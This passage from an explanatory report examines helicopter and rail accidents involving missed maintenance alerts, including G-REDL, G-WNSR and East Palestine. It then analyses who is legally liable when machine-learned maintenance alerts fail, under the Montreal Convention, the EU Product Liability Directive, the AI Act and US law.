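Pyle disagreed with the AAIB about the cause. He held that the crack had probably come from spalling, in which the surface of a bearing flakes away under repeated load. But he said he would still have a reasonable doubt if he had to apply the criminal standard of proof.

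Pyle listed three failures under reasonable precautions, all by Bond: not carrying out the task in the manual, not using the recognised procedure to communicate with Eurocopter, and misidentifying the particle. He accepted that manufacturer and operator shared responsibility for following procedures, but held that this did not excuse Bond from doing maintenance according to the manual. He rejected the families' argument that Bond had wider problems with training, record-keeping and management. He also refused to allow questions about possible failures by the CAA because he saw too little evidence to justify them.

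The two inquiries had largely the same evidence but assigned responsibility differently. The AAIB's list includes weaknesses in Eurocopter's design, while Pyle's list of precautions covers only Bond's mistakes. They differed partly because they were answering different questions. An investigator trying to prevent the next accident has good reason to examine the magnets, even if their designer broke no rule.

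No prosecution followed. According to the law firm CMS's *North Sea Helicopter Disaster FAI Findings Announced*, prosecutors decided in March 2013 that the evidence was insufficient. Bond admitted not following the manual, but Bond Offshore Helicopters (2014) emphasised Pyle's finding that the correct procedure might not have led to the gearbox's removal.

Pyle did find this. He thought Bond might have rejected the gearbox after opening it, but he did not consider it proved, because nobody knew how much debris was on the magnets. Eurocopter's expert pointed out that nobody knew because Bond had not looked. When someone wrongly dismisses an alert, investigators likewise don't know what an inspection would have found.

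A SHAP-style explanation would probably not have changed the outcome. The chip warnings already identified the detector, and the vibration system raised no relevant alert to explain. After the accident, Eurocopter's designers calculated additional indicators from the stored vibration data and found that two had risen in the final weeks, but its specialists judged that they would not have recommended any maintenance if they had seen these before the accident. Some of the bearing indicators were also invalid because the software used the wrong sensor for one set and the wrong gear ratios for another, so a chart based on them would have been wrong too.

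Using the standard form might have changed the outcome. Bond would have had to specify the warnings that the system had generated, so Eurocopter would probably have seen in writing that they came from the epicyclic module. The form would certainly have helped the inquiry, because Pyle heard conflicting accounts of the telephone calls and could not decide which to believe.

A different review procedure had the best chance of preventing the accident. Bond could have required a second engineer to check that the task in the manual had been completed before approving the decision to cancel the gearbox replacement. That engineer might have noticed that it had not been. Replacing the gearbox as planned would also have removed the cracked gear, regardless of how anyone interpreted the particle.

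In 2005 an operator removed a similar gear because of spalling, and a laboratory examined it but did not identify the cracks inside. The AAIB thought that finding them might have led to action at that time. Because workshops can miss faults, an airline that relies on their findings to label alerts as true or false risks labelling a true alert as false.

EASA ordered checks of the chip detectors on 11 April 2009, ten days after the crash, according to the AAIB. But in 2016 the same kind of gear failed in an EC225, a related Super Puma model, killing 13 people in Norway, as described in the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*. Establishing who mishandled the particle in 2009 was not enough to prevent another such failure.

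### The Sikorsky S-92A G-WNSR, 2016

On 28 December 2016, a bearing failed in the tail rotor control mechanism of G-WNSR, a Sikorsky S-92A helicopter that CHC Scotia flew from Aberdeen to North Sea gas platforms. The damage spread to the unit that moves the mechanism, and the pilots lost control of the helicopter's direction just above the West Franklin platform. The helicopter landed heavily, turned through about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of a deck 43 metres above the sea. The two pilots and nine passengers were unhurt.

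The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018) shows that the monitoring system detected the problem the day before the accident. The system compared high-frequency vibration in the tail gearbox with the helicopter's earlier readings. A normal value was about 1.0, and the limit was 1.75. The first reading above the limit came 3.5 operating hours before the helicopter returned to Aberdeen on 27 December, and the last reading that day was just over 17, nearly ten times the limit.

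That evening a licensed engineer, whom the AAIB calls Engineer A, left work for an hour because police had called him about an attempted break-in at his garage. When he came back, his supervisor assigned him to G-WNSR. He downloaded the data, and the main software showed everything as normal. The bearing measurement was in a separate tool, which graphed it but did not raise an alert automatically.

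The graph rescaled itself to fit the highest reading, which pushed the red limit line close to the bottom of the screen. Engineer A had never seen it there, and he asked a colleague, Engineer B, for help. They suspected that a reading had gone over the limit and tried to zoom in to see by how much, but the zoom did not work. They wondered whether the strange scale was a software fault.

Engineer A decided to mention it to his supervisor later. He finished the other maintenance, returned to the computer at about 11.45 p.m. and, having forgotten about the graph, released the helicopter to service.

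As a second check, CHC had a support team in Norway that reviewed each day's data the following day. The team found the high readings but did not call Aberdeen until 1.11 p.m., more than four hours after the accident. The helicopter had taken off at 7.22 a.m.

The monitoring system recorded more evidence on the first flight that morning, when the last 9 of 12 readings were over the limit. The pilots could not see these readings. As the helicopter lifted off from the Elgin platform, it swung 45 degrees to the right. The pilots landed again, decided that the wind was responsible and took off for West Franklin.

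The AAIB did not determine why the bearing failed, but it identified the engineers' human limitations and the software's design as reasons why nobody recognised the warning. The software's manufacturer had not documented a fault in how users could view the data. Its guide recommended a different method, but maintenance staff did not always use it. CHC's own investigation found that the company's flowchart for reviewing data left out the bearing tool.

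Engineer A's part in the G-WNSR accident is easy to identify. He downloaded the data, saw something odd and signed the release, and he told his managers what had happened as soon as he realised. A full account would also include the graph's automatic scale, the broken zoom, the incomplete flowchart and a second check that came too late. The AAIB report does not mention punishment, but AAIB reports do not apportion blame or liability, so this does not show whether CHC or the CAA took action against anyone.

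A SHAP chart would have explained very little, because this graph showed only one measurement of one gearbox, and the engineers knew which gearbox it was. They needed to know how large the reading was. A line of text such as "Latest reading 17, limit 1.75" would probably have been enough, because Engineer A was uneasy even without it.

A better record would probably have changed the outcome if the software had required it before Engineer A released the helicopter. If he had been unable to close the graph without entering a disposition, his mental note would have become a written one that his supervisor could see. The same entry written from memory after the release would have helped only the investigators.

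Two changes to the review procedure could also have prevented the accident. CHC could have blocked the release until someone had decided how to handle the reading above the limit, or the team in Norway could have reviewed the data before the first flight of the day. A modest change in procedure would more likely have prevented this accident than the other two.

Such a review would still miss faults that develop faster. The accident happened only five operating hours after the first high reading, and a helicopter can fly for longer than that in a day. If the bearing had deteriorated one flight later, the engineers would have seen nothing unusual on the evening of 27 December. The AAIB's two recommendations were about getting vibration data to people sooner, and AIN's *UK S-92 Accident Investigators Recommend Real-time HUMS* (2018) described the report as a case for real-time monitoring.

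### The East Palestine derailment, 2023

Railways use trackside detectors to measure the temperature of wheel bearings as trains pass. On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train passed three of these detectors before it derailed at East Palestine. WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* reports that 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying toxic chemicals. Officials later chose to release and burn vinyl chloride from five tank cars.

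The bearing was 38°F hotter than the surrounding air at the first detector and hotter still at the second, 11 miles further on in Salem. The Hill's *Four systemic safety issues the East Palestine crash report may point to* reports that both readings were below the level at which the company required an inspection. By the third detector, in East Palestine, the bearing was 253°F hotter than the surrounding air. The NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* reports that the crew received its first hot-bearing warning there.

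The reading at Salem was wrong. Fortune (2024) reported from the NTSB's hearing that surveillance footage showed a fire under the rail car as it went through the town. Heat from a burning bearing can take time to reach the outside of the axle, where a detector can measure it.

Norfolk Southern also had analysts at a central desk who watched the detector readings. According to Roll Call (2024), the desk received only a non-critical alert from the second detector. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, conducted a separate investigation. Its *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ-2023-1813* (2024) found that the failed bearing was the probable cause and that the desk's procedures and staffing may have contributed. Trains magazine quotes the FRA as explaining that the company had one analyst on each 12-hour shift, which may have led to an alert going unnoticed.

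The FRA therefore pointed to the company's staffing rather than the analyst's inattention, which is sensible because one person watching alerts for 12 hours will miss some. But the FRA said only that staffing "may have" contributed, and it is unclear what a second analyst would have done with a non-critical alert. If the procedure did not call for stopping the train, an analyst could have read the alert promptly and let the train continue without breaking the rules.

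Norfolk Southern's thresholds and staffing also broke no federal standard for the detectors, because none existed. Railways had installed the detectors voluntarily and chosen their own alarm levels, so an inspector had little basis for penalising the company for setting a threshold too high. The NTSB recommended that the FRA regulate both the detectors and how railways respond to their warnings. The company did agree in 2024 to pay $600 million to settle a class action over the derailment, without admitting liability.

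Norfolk Southern later tightened its alert thresholds, which gives its desk more alerts to handle. The six largest railways also agreed to stop trains when a bearing is more than 170°F above the surrounding temperature, and to install detectors an average of 15 miles apart. Fortune doubts that either measure would have prevented this derailment. The reading in Salem was below the 170°F threshold. The last two detectors were roughly 19 miles apart, so one placed 15 miles after Salem would have warned the crew only about four miles sooner.

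A SHAP-style explanation could have made things worse. If a model had scored the bearing at Salem, the chart would have shown a moderately warm bearing, because that is what the detector measured, and an analyst could reasonably have let the train continue on that basis. The camera footage would have been far more useful because it did not depend on the detector, but only if somebody had been watching it as the train passed.

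A better record of the alert could have shown investigators when it reached the desk, whether the analyst opened it and what else was on the screen, but it would not have prevented the accident.

The company might have prevented the derailment by requiring the desk to contact the crew whenever a bearing was markedly hotter at one detector than at the previous one, even if both readings were below the threshold. To judge whether this rule was practical, the company would have needed to know how often healthy bearings warm up by the same amount, because it would probably have abandoned a rule that stopped fifty fault-free trains a day.

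The desk was also involved in the derailment of another Norfolk Southern train, 14M10, which caused about $6.1 million in damage but no reported injuries. The NTSB identified problems with the crew's performance, the desk's procedures and an incorrectly wired detector. Both derailments therefore had causes beyond one analyst's inattention.

### The search for a machine-learning case

As of October 2026, there seems to be no widely known accident or serious incident that investigators have attributed to a machine-learned maintenance alert. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because it isn't based on a systematic search of accident databases. Even such a search could easily miss a case, since a report on a failed bearing may not mention the model that was supposed to detect the fault.

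Such an accident is clearly possible. In the CAA's helicopter trial, a learned model missed bearing damage that the older system detected. A learned model can also detect a defect too late. The AAIB cites a 2012 CAA study which concluded that anomaly detection could find tail rotor defects, but was unlikely to give a warning much earlier than the end of the last flight before the failure.

Suppose the hypothetical engine had scored 0.30 instead of 0.70, so that no reviewer saw it, and a bearing failed in flight a week later. The investigators would have a broken bearing and perhaps a complete set of signed inspection records. Unless they asked for the scores from earlier flights, they might conclude that the bearing had failed without warning.

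In the G-REDL investigation, the AAIB found the 667 hidden chip warnings only by going through the data in detail. By chance, a team of its inspectors was at Bond's base on other business when the helicopter crashed, and secured the maintenance records immediately. In the G-WNSR investigation, investigators could recreate the graph that the two engineers had seen because they still had the original data. A learned model could be harder to recover than a wiring fault in a detector, which is usually still there when investigators arrive, because the supplier may have retrained the model by then.

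Even if the investigators could reproduce the score of 0.30, they would still have to decide whether it was a mistake. They could check what happened to other engines with similar readings. If hundreds of those engines had stayed healthy, the low score was reasonable, and the sensors probably could not reveal this fault. If most had failed soon afterwards, the model should have given a higher score, and the investigators could examine its training data and who approved the model. Eurocopter's designers did something similar for G-REDL when they asked whether better vibration indicators would have led to maintenance.

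Harm from a false alert would be even harder to recognise. If a mechanic opened a healthy gearbox because of a false alert and left a tool inside, investigators would find the tool and attribute the accident to the mechanic. They would learn that the model had contributed only if the work order recorded which alert had led to the job.

Investigators may not learn of some events promptly. CHC reported the G-WNSR accident, in which a helicopter nearly fell off a platform, to the CAA on the day it happened, but the AAIB learned of it from the media eight days later. An engine failure on the ground, or a safe return after a missed fault, will usually attract less attention.

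Whenever a monitored part fails, investigators could routinely ask airlines what scores the model gave it on the preceding flights and which version of the model produced them. If airlines answered even when there had been no alert, safety agencies could compare cases across operators and find out whether the same model had missed the same kind of fault before.

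## Who is legally liable when harm follows

Compensation, regulatory sanctions and criminal punishment have separate rules and require different proof. A regulator can suspend an airline whose passengers all landed safely, and a court can order an airline to pay passengers even if no regulator has fined it. After the crash of G-REDL, prosecutors brought no charges and the judge who held the inquiry had no power to award damages, but neither fact decided whether the families had a right to compensation.

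### Passenger claims against the airline

The Montreal Convention of 1999 governs most injury claims by passengers on international flights. The airline must pay for death or bodily injury caused by an accident on board or during boarding or disembarking. The passenger does not have to show that anyone made a mistake. The airline cannot avoid paying the first 151,880 special drawing rights (SDR, a unit based on five major currencies), roughly $210,000, by showing that it was careful. That limit has applied since 28 December 2024.

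The airline must also pay for losses above this limit unless it proves either that neither it nor its servants or agents were negligent, or that a third party's negligence was the only cause. For example, if an engine failure injures a passenger whose losses come to 400,000 SDR, the airline owes the first 151,880 SDR in any case, and owes the other 248,120 SDR unless it can prove one of these defenses.

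Because the airline has the burden of proof, a poor record of an alert hurts the airline more than the passenger. If the reviewer dismissed the invented engine's alert and wrote only "false alert", the airline has little evidence that the decision was careful.

An airline that subcontracts engine monitoring to an analytics supplier has to control the work, so a court might well treat the supplier as the airline's agent. Even if the court did not, an airline that blamed the supplier would need to show that its own choice of supplier, alert threshold and review procedure did not contribute to the harm.

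In 2019 an engine on a Laudamotion aircraft exploded during take-off from London, and the blast from the other engine threw a passenger several metres as she left by an emergency exit. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that an airline can owe compensation for a psychological injury as serious as hers even if the passenger has no physical injury. Her claim didn't depend on why the engine exploded or who should have noticed a problem.

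The convention rules out punitive damages and gives passengers two years to sue. It does not cover the crew or people on the ground, who rely on national law. Passengers on domestic flights in the United States sue under state law.

Once the airline has paid, it can try to recover the money from the supplier, the engine manufacturer or the repair organisation. The convention preserves any existing right of recourse but does not create one, so the airline's chances depend on national law and its contracts.

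### Airworthiness duties and error reports

Section 121.363 of the US federal regulations allows an airline to arrange for others to do its maintenance, but this does not relieve the airline of its own responsibility. The EU divides the duties much as Britain does, in three annexes to Regulation 1321/2014: Part-M for the airline, Part-CAMO for its airworthiness managers and Part-145 for the repair organisation. Part-CAMO also requires the managers to ensure that subcontracted work meets the same requirements. An airline's use of a supplier's model does not transfer any of these duties to the supplier.

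Regulators can act on a breach before anyone gets hurt. They can fine an airline, or restrict or suspend its approval. They can also act against individuals, but mainly those who hold a licence. A certifying engineer holds one, a reviewer may not, and the data scientist who suggested the alert threshold almost certainly doesn't. Personal sanctions can therefore fall most easily on the engineer, even if the threshold mattered more.

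Sanctions can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, maintenance staff and others to report certain safety occurrences within 72 hours, and it protects those who do. An employer may not penalise staff because of what a report contains. National authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only through a report, unless criminal law applies. The protection does not apply if someone acted wilfully, or showed a severe disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility.

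A reviewer who realises a day later that they were wrong to dismiss an alert should be able to report the mistake without losing their job. The report may also prevent engine damage. However, reporting does not protect the airline from a passenger's claim, and a court may still examine the same facts. A data scientist at a supplier that no aviation authority oversees can report voluntarily but may have no duty to do so.

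### Criminal liability

A criminal conviction usually requires much worse conduct than a civil claim does. In England and Wales, an individual commits gross negligence manslaughter only if there was a serious and obvious risk of death. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not look at images of a boy's eyes that showed signs of a dangerous condition, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because it judged the risk by what she knew at the time and excluded what she would have learned from the images.

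By that reasoning, a reviewer who never opened the alert may have a better defence to manslaughter than one who read "probable bearing failure" and dismissed it. An explanation that makes the danger plain can therefore increase a reviewer's risk of prosecution. This is another reason to keep an exact copy of what was on the screen.

A British company commits corporate manslaughter if a gross breach of its duty of care causes a death and the way its senior management organised its activities was a substantial part of that breach. If senior managers knew that reviewers had forty alerts waiting and ignored repeated requests for more staff, prosecutors would have some initial evidence of senior management's part in the breach.

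Civil and criminal liability can differ, as they did after the Concorde crash of 2000. A French court convicted Continental Airlines and one of its mechanics of involuntary manslaughter in 2010, because a metal strip he had fitted fell off another aircraft onto the runway. An appeal court overturned both convictions in 2012 but upheld Continental's civil liability.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

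Passengers may also want to sue whoever made the faulty product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU's 1985 directive on such claims. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026). A person who suffers harm must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

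Software now counts as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) cites recital 13, which treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. According to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German government's bill covered software however the supplier provides it, so a model that runs on the supplier's own computers should also count as a product.

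Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the directive does not generally cover services. In the second helicopter trial, GE's analysts chose which alerts to pass on to Bristow. A passenger harmed by an analyst's mistake in such a service today might have to prove negligence, while the same mistake by the software could lead to liability without proof of negligence.

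The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, except property used exclusively for professional purposes. An airline therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of a wrecked engine. The airline may be able to recover what it has paid to injured passengers, because anyone who takes over an injured person's rights under law or contract can bring that person's claim.

#### What makes a model defective

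A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A missed fault does not by itself make a model defective. If a supplier openly sells a model that detects 90% of faults, people can expect it to miss some. But if the purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the directive requires courts to consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A supplier that marketed its model as a way to reduce engine failures could therefore be more likely to be held liable than one that promised fewer delays.

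Courts must also consider the product's foreseeable use, the effect of connected products and any ability to keep learning. For example, a supplier that knows reviewers will have two minutes for each alert can't easily defend a screen that takes ten minutes to understand.

The manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a software update within its control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. It has control if it can still supply updates. A supplier that can retrain the hypothetical model is therefore responsible for bad retraining and for failing to correct a model that has drifted badly. However, a model is not defective merely because a later version is better.

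An airline can also become a manufacturer if it develops a model for its own use, or if it substantially modifies somebody else's model without that manufacturer's consent and puts it into service. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* notes that training an AI system on one's own data could count as such a modification. The airline's status as a manufacturer would add little to a passenger's rights on an international flight, because the Montreal Convention controls all damages claims against the airline, but it could matter to someone on the ground.

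Retraining also complicates the start date. Suppose an airline installed a model in 2025 and the supplier retrains it in 2027. The 2025 model falls under the old rules, which do not mention software. The German government reasons that if the retraining is a substantial modification, the law should treat the retrained model as a new product. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the risk or changes the hazard. A supplier that planned for quarterly retraining from the start could argue that no retraining is substantial.

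Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, but airliners fly for much longer. A claim against the manufacturer of a fifteen-year-old engine will therefore usually be too late, while a claim against the supplier of a two-year-old AI model will not. Lawyers for injured passengers may look at the software first because it is newer.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

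A passenger cannot normally see the model, its training data or the alert record. Under the directive, a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a supplier may have to explain its files instead of just delivering raw logs.

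German law will go further by also letting courts order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers, software providers and authorities, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). In a claim against the engine manufacturer, for instance, a court could order the analytics supplier to hand over its results. An independent expert can check source code or training data for secrets before the other side sees them. The upper house wanted special protection for repair and maintenance businesses, but the Bundestag did not adopt it.

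The court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Defendants can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

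The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. A supplier that overwrote the old model before anyone sued may have nothing to hand over, and it is unclear whether the court could then presume a defect because the evidence is missing. The claimant would probably rely on the presumption for complex products instead. An airline should require its supplier by contract to keep old versions, rather than rely on the directive.

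#### National laws

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having drafts. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), dated 3 November, listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, and omitted Germany, which had published its act on 27 October. According to Matheson, Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government expected to meet the deadline.

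If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, an injured passenger generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National judges must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the passenger might have a claim against the state for the delay.

National laws will differ. The directive contains a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps this defence for most products, but Finland excludes it. The directive's presumption for complex products applies only when a claimant faces "excessive" difficulties, but Finland and Sweden leave out that word. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this omission. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) expects the old and new rules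 to operate together for about ten years.

Great Britain keeps its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the 1985 directive. The Law Commission is reviewing the act, including how it applies to AI. Northern Ireland must follow the new directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress there by September 2026.

### American product liability and negligence

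The United States has no equivalent federal statute, so most claims against manufacturers arise under state law. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, but in many states a claimant who challenges the design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. If the product is a retrained model, its previous version may count as that alternative.

State law is less settled on whether software is a product, but a case about a paper aviation chart offers a useful precedent. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court treated an approach chart for Las Vegas as a defective product after an airliner crashed there. The chart's numbers were correct, but it showed two views of the approach at very different scales, which could mislead a pilot. In 2025, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the company behind a chatbot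 app to proceed, though neither case concerned a maintenance model.

Negligence does not depend on whether software is a product. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. In symbols, leaving out the precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. In the earlier threshold example, the precaution is keeping the original threshold, and its cost is that of the extra false alerts. By this test, moving to the stricter threshold was negligent if each missed fault would cause an expected loss above the break-even figure of £50,000. The court would count the passengers' losses as well as the airline's.

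A signed document showing that a manager expected six missed faults instead of two would be strong evidence for either side. If the manager counted only repair costs, the passenger's lawyer would want to show it to the jury. Some companies may therefore prefer to write nothing down. But American courts allow each side to demand extensive records before trial, and can penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence it should have kept. A manager who can't explain the threshold may also make a poor witness.

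The United States and England treat accident investigators' reports differently in court. US law lets lawyers use the NTSB's factual findings in a damages claim, but not its conclusions about the accident. In England, the Court of Appeal accepted an AAIB report as evidence in a civil claim in 2014.

### The EU AI Act and the withdrawn liability directive

The EU's AI Act has limited direct effect on airliners. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI systems in certain regulated products from most of the Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists those products and includes the EU's main aviation safety regulation only for unmanned aircraft, so airliners are not on the list. The separate list of high-risk uses does not mention aircraft maintenance. The invented model therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk rules. The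 airline must still take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the Act does not require any particular level of knowledge.

The Act applies to airliners indirectly, through Article 108. When the European Commission makes aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it has to take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight. Article 108 originally covered rules on airworthiness, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles of the aviation regulation to which the duty was extended in July 2026. Because the duty falls on the Commission, an airline has nothing new to comply with until the Commission adopts such rules. EASA's drafts are part of that work.

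Under the European Parliament and Council's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system used only for efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. A model that predicts cabin fan failures is probably outside the definition. If an airline has cancelled an inspection because of a model's alerts, it is harder to argue that the model's failure would endanger nobody, even though regulators would have classed that inspection as unrelated to safety.

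This also affects product liability. A claimant who proves a breach of a mandatory safety requirement gains a presumption that the product was defective. The Act's record-keeping requirement does not directly bind the supplier of an airliner model, so a missing log would not by itself give the passenger that presumption. The passenger would need to prove a breach of aviation rules instead.

In 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. In some cases, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. That could have helped a person injured after a model failed to raise an alert. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

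National law therefore still governs how to prove fault against those who use AI, such as an airline's maintenance managers, as well as the airline's own claim for a wrecked engine. The proposal would not have covered every claim, because its recitals excluded damage caused by a human decision when the AI system had only given information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage could be traced to a person without special rules. This assumes that human review makes responsibility traceable, and the exclusion would have left out most cases in which a reviewer dismissed an alert.

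### How contracts move the cost

A contract between an airline and a supplier can determine who ultimately pays, but it cannot take away a passenger's rights under the directive. Suppose an engine failure injures ten passengers, with losses of 400,000 SDR each, or 4 million SDR in total, and the airline cannot disprove negligence. The contract caps the supplier's payments to the airline at 500,000 SDR.

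| Who the passengers sue | What the contract provides | Airline finally pays | Supplier finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Cap on what the airline can recover | 3.5 million SDR | 0.5 million SDR |
| Supplier | Cap only | 0, unless the supplier can claim a contribution | 4 million SDR |
| Supplier | Cap, and the airline reimburses the supplier for passenger claims above it | 3.5 million SDR | 0.5 million SDR |

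The third arrangement gives the same result whichever party the passengers sue. It can also weaken the supplier's incentive to test a new model, because the airline bears most of the cost of a mistake. The airline's insurer should read such a clause before the airline signs it.

An airline that uses IATA's standard agreement for ground services generally gives up claims against the service company, and protects it from other people's claims, unless the company intended harm or acted recklessly. A limited exception covers negligent damage to the aircraft itself. Under terms like these, a contractor that is clearly at fault can end up paying only a small part of the loss.

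A supplier's contract may also describe its alerts as advisory and require the airline to verify them independently. This can help the supplier in a dispute with the airline, but it is less useful against a passenger, who never agreed to the contract. A clear warning in the instructions may still affect whether the product is considered defective.

Reed Smith advises companies to specify in their contracts who is responsible for safety updates and how each side will get the information it needs to defend a claim. An airline could accept a lower cap on the supplier's liability in exchange for access to this information, since a higher cap would be of little use if the supplier had deleted the model version that would prove the airline's case.

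### A retrained model raises no alert

In the earlier hypothetical example, the supplier retrained its model without announcing it, which lowered an engine's score from 0.70 to 0.55, too low for an alert. In this version, the engine fails on an international flight and injures passengers.

The passengers' simplest claim is against the airline. For losses above 151,880 SDR, the airline would have to show that it was not negligent. That would be difficult if it had accepted a contract that allowed unannounced changes and had never checked the model's behaviour. A regulator could question the same decisions.

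The supplier could be liable under the new EU directive if it covers this version of the model. The supplier cannot defend itself by arguing that the model was sound when first sold. It could argue that the new version is better overall because it detects 19 of 20 known failures, while the old one detected 18. It is an open question whether a version that protects more passengers can be defective because it failed to protect the passengers in this case. The court might give more weight to whether the supplier had compared the two versions on past failures and noticed that the new one no longer gave alerts for engines like this one.

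The claimant must also show that the missing alert led to the injury. The supplier may argue that a reviewer would have dismissed an alert at 0.70 anyway, or that mechanics would have found nothing. Pyle faced the same uncertainty over the gearbox that Bond had not opened. The best evidence would be both model versions, the stored readings, the test results and what the airline did about earlier alerts with similar scores. If reviewers sent mechanics to nearly all of those engines and the mechanics usually found damage, a causal link is likely, and the presumption for complex products might then establish it.

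If the airline retrained the model on its own data or raised the threshold itself, the supplier could argue that the airline's decision was at fault. The contract should therefore require both sides to record every change and who approved it. Without such a record, the airline may be unable to recover even the capped amount.

### A reviewer dismisses a true alert

In the second case, the model works. It scores the engine at 0.70 and raises an alert. SHAP correctly shows that vibration raised the score by 0.25, but the language model that writes the explanation on the reviewer's screen describes the vibration as reassuring. The reviewer dismisses the alert, and the engine fails.

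The reviewer works for the airline, so the reviewer's negligence counts as the airline's. If passengers sue the reviewer over something done at work, the reviewer can also rely on the Montreal Convention's limits on liability. A prosecutor would have to show that the reviewer was at fault even though the screen showed no danger. If the airline had not trained reviewers in the limits of these explanations, its managers would find it harder to defend their conduct than the reviewer would.

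The passengers could also sue the supplier, because the explanation module is software, which the directive covers. The supplier could not reduce the passengers' damages by blaming the reviewer, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the directive. National law might still let the supplier recover a share from the airline. The Las Vegas chart is a close American parallel, since its correct numbers did not excuse its misleading picture.

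The supplier's best argument may be that the text did not cause the harm, because the alert was right and the reviewer might have dismissed it anyway. The fraud-review experiment, in which Shapley explanations had no clear effect on accuracy, would give this argument only weak support because those explanations were not simply wrong. A reason that the reviewer entered at the time, such as "vibration normal according to summary", would be much stronger evidence of why the alert was dismissed than testimony given two years later.

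A correct but confusing chart is harder to call defective. If the second temperature probe had pushed temperature down the ranking, as the method prescribes, the passenger would have to argue that the supplier should have grouped the probes or warned reviewers about the effect. The supplier's instructions, its tests with reviewers and any earlier complaints would then matter more than the SHAP values.

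If the contract makes the airline responsible for verifying every alert, the airline will probably bear most of the cost. It could ask for an exception where the displayed text contradicts the model's own output. The two companies could easily check stored records for such a contradiction, so they would have less to argue about.

### A false alert leads to a faulty repair

In the third case, the engine is healthy but the model raises an alert. The reviewer orders an inspection. A mechanic disconnects a fuel line to reach the suspected part and does not tighten it properly afterwards. Another engineer signs the release to service, and the leaking fuel catches fire in flight.

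The airline again faces the passengers' claims. It can't easily present the repair organisation as an unconnected third party, because that organisation was doing the airline's maintenance. The repair organisation could face a negligence claim and action by its regulator. The person who signed may face questions about their licence, depending on what the signature covered and what checks were reasonable. The main evidence will be the work order, the tightening record, the tool used and the condition of the fuel line.

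The supplier is in a better position here. The repair would not have happened without the alert, but courts usually require a closer connection to the harm, and a loose fuel line is mainly a risk of bad repair work. One false alert is also weak evidence of a defect, because 28 out of 29 alerts are false at the invented airline's original threshold, and the airline knew that when it chose the threshold.

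The case against the supplier would be stronger if a faulty update had exhausted the mechanics with hundreds of false alerts in a week, or if the alert had recommended a specific, unsuitable repair. The lawyers would then need the alert history and the exact text that reached the hangar, neither of which is normally part of a repair record. If the work order does not include the alert's number, the supplier may never hear of the claim.

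The airline also chose to order invasive work based on the alert. If a camera inspection could have shown in an hour that the engine was healthy, a court might ask why the reviewer did not order one first. Under a contract like IATA's standard agreement, the airline could pay nearly all of the passengers' damages even though the repair organisation's mechanic left the fuel line loose.

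## Whether explanations settle who is responsible

A court can order an airline to pay for an engine failure without deciding whether anyone there deserves blame. The passengers may still want to know, and so may the reviewer who dismissed the alert. In a test case using the invented engine, the engine scores 0.70 and the alert is correct. The reviewer knows that a mechanic replaced the temperature sensor the day before, assumes the new sensor reads high, and dismisses the alert without checking. The engine fails a week later.

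### The responsibility gap

The best-known reason to doubt that anyone is responsible in such cases comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper about machines that learn. His argument has five steps:

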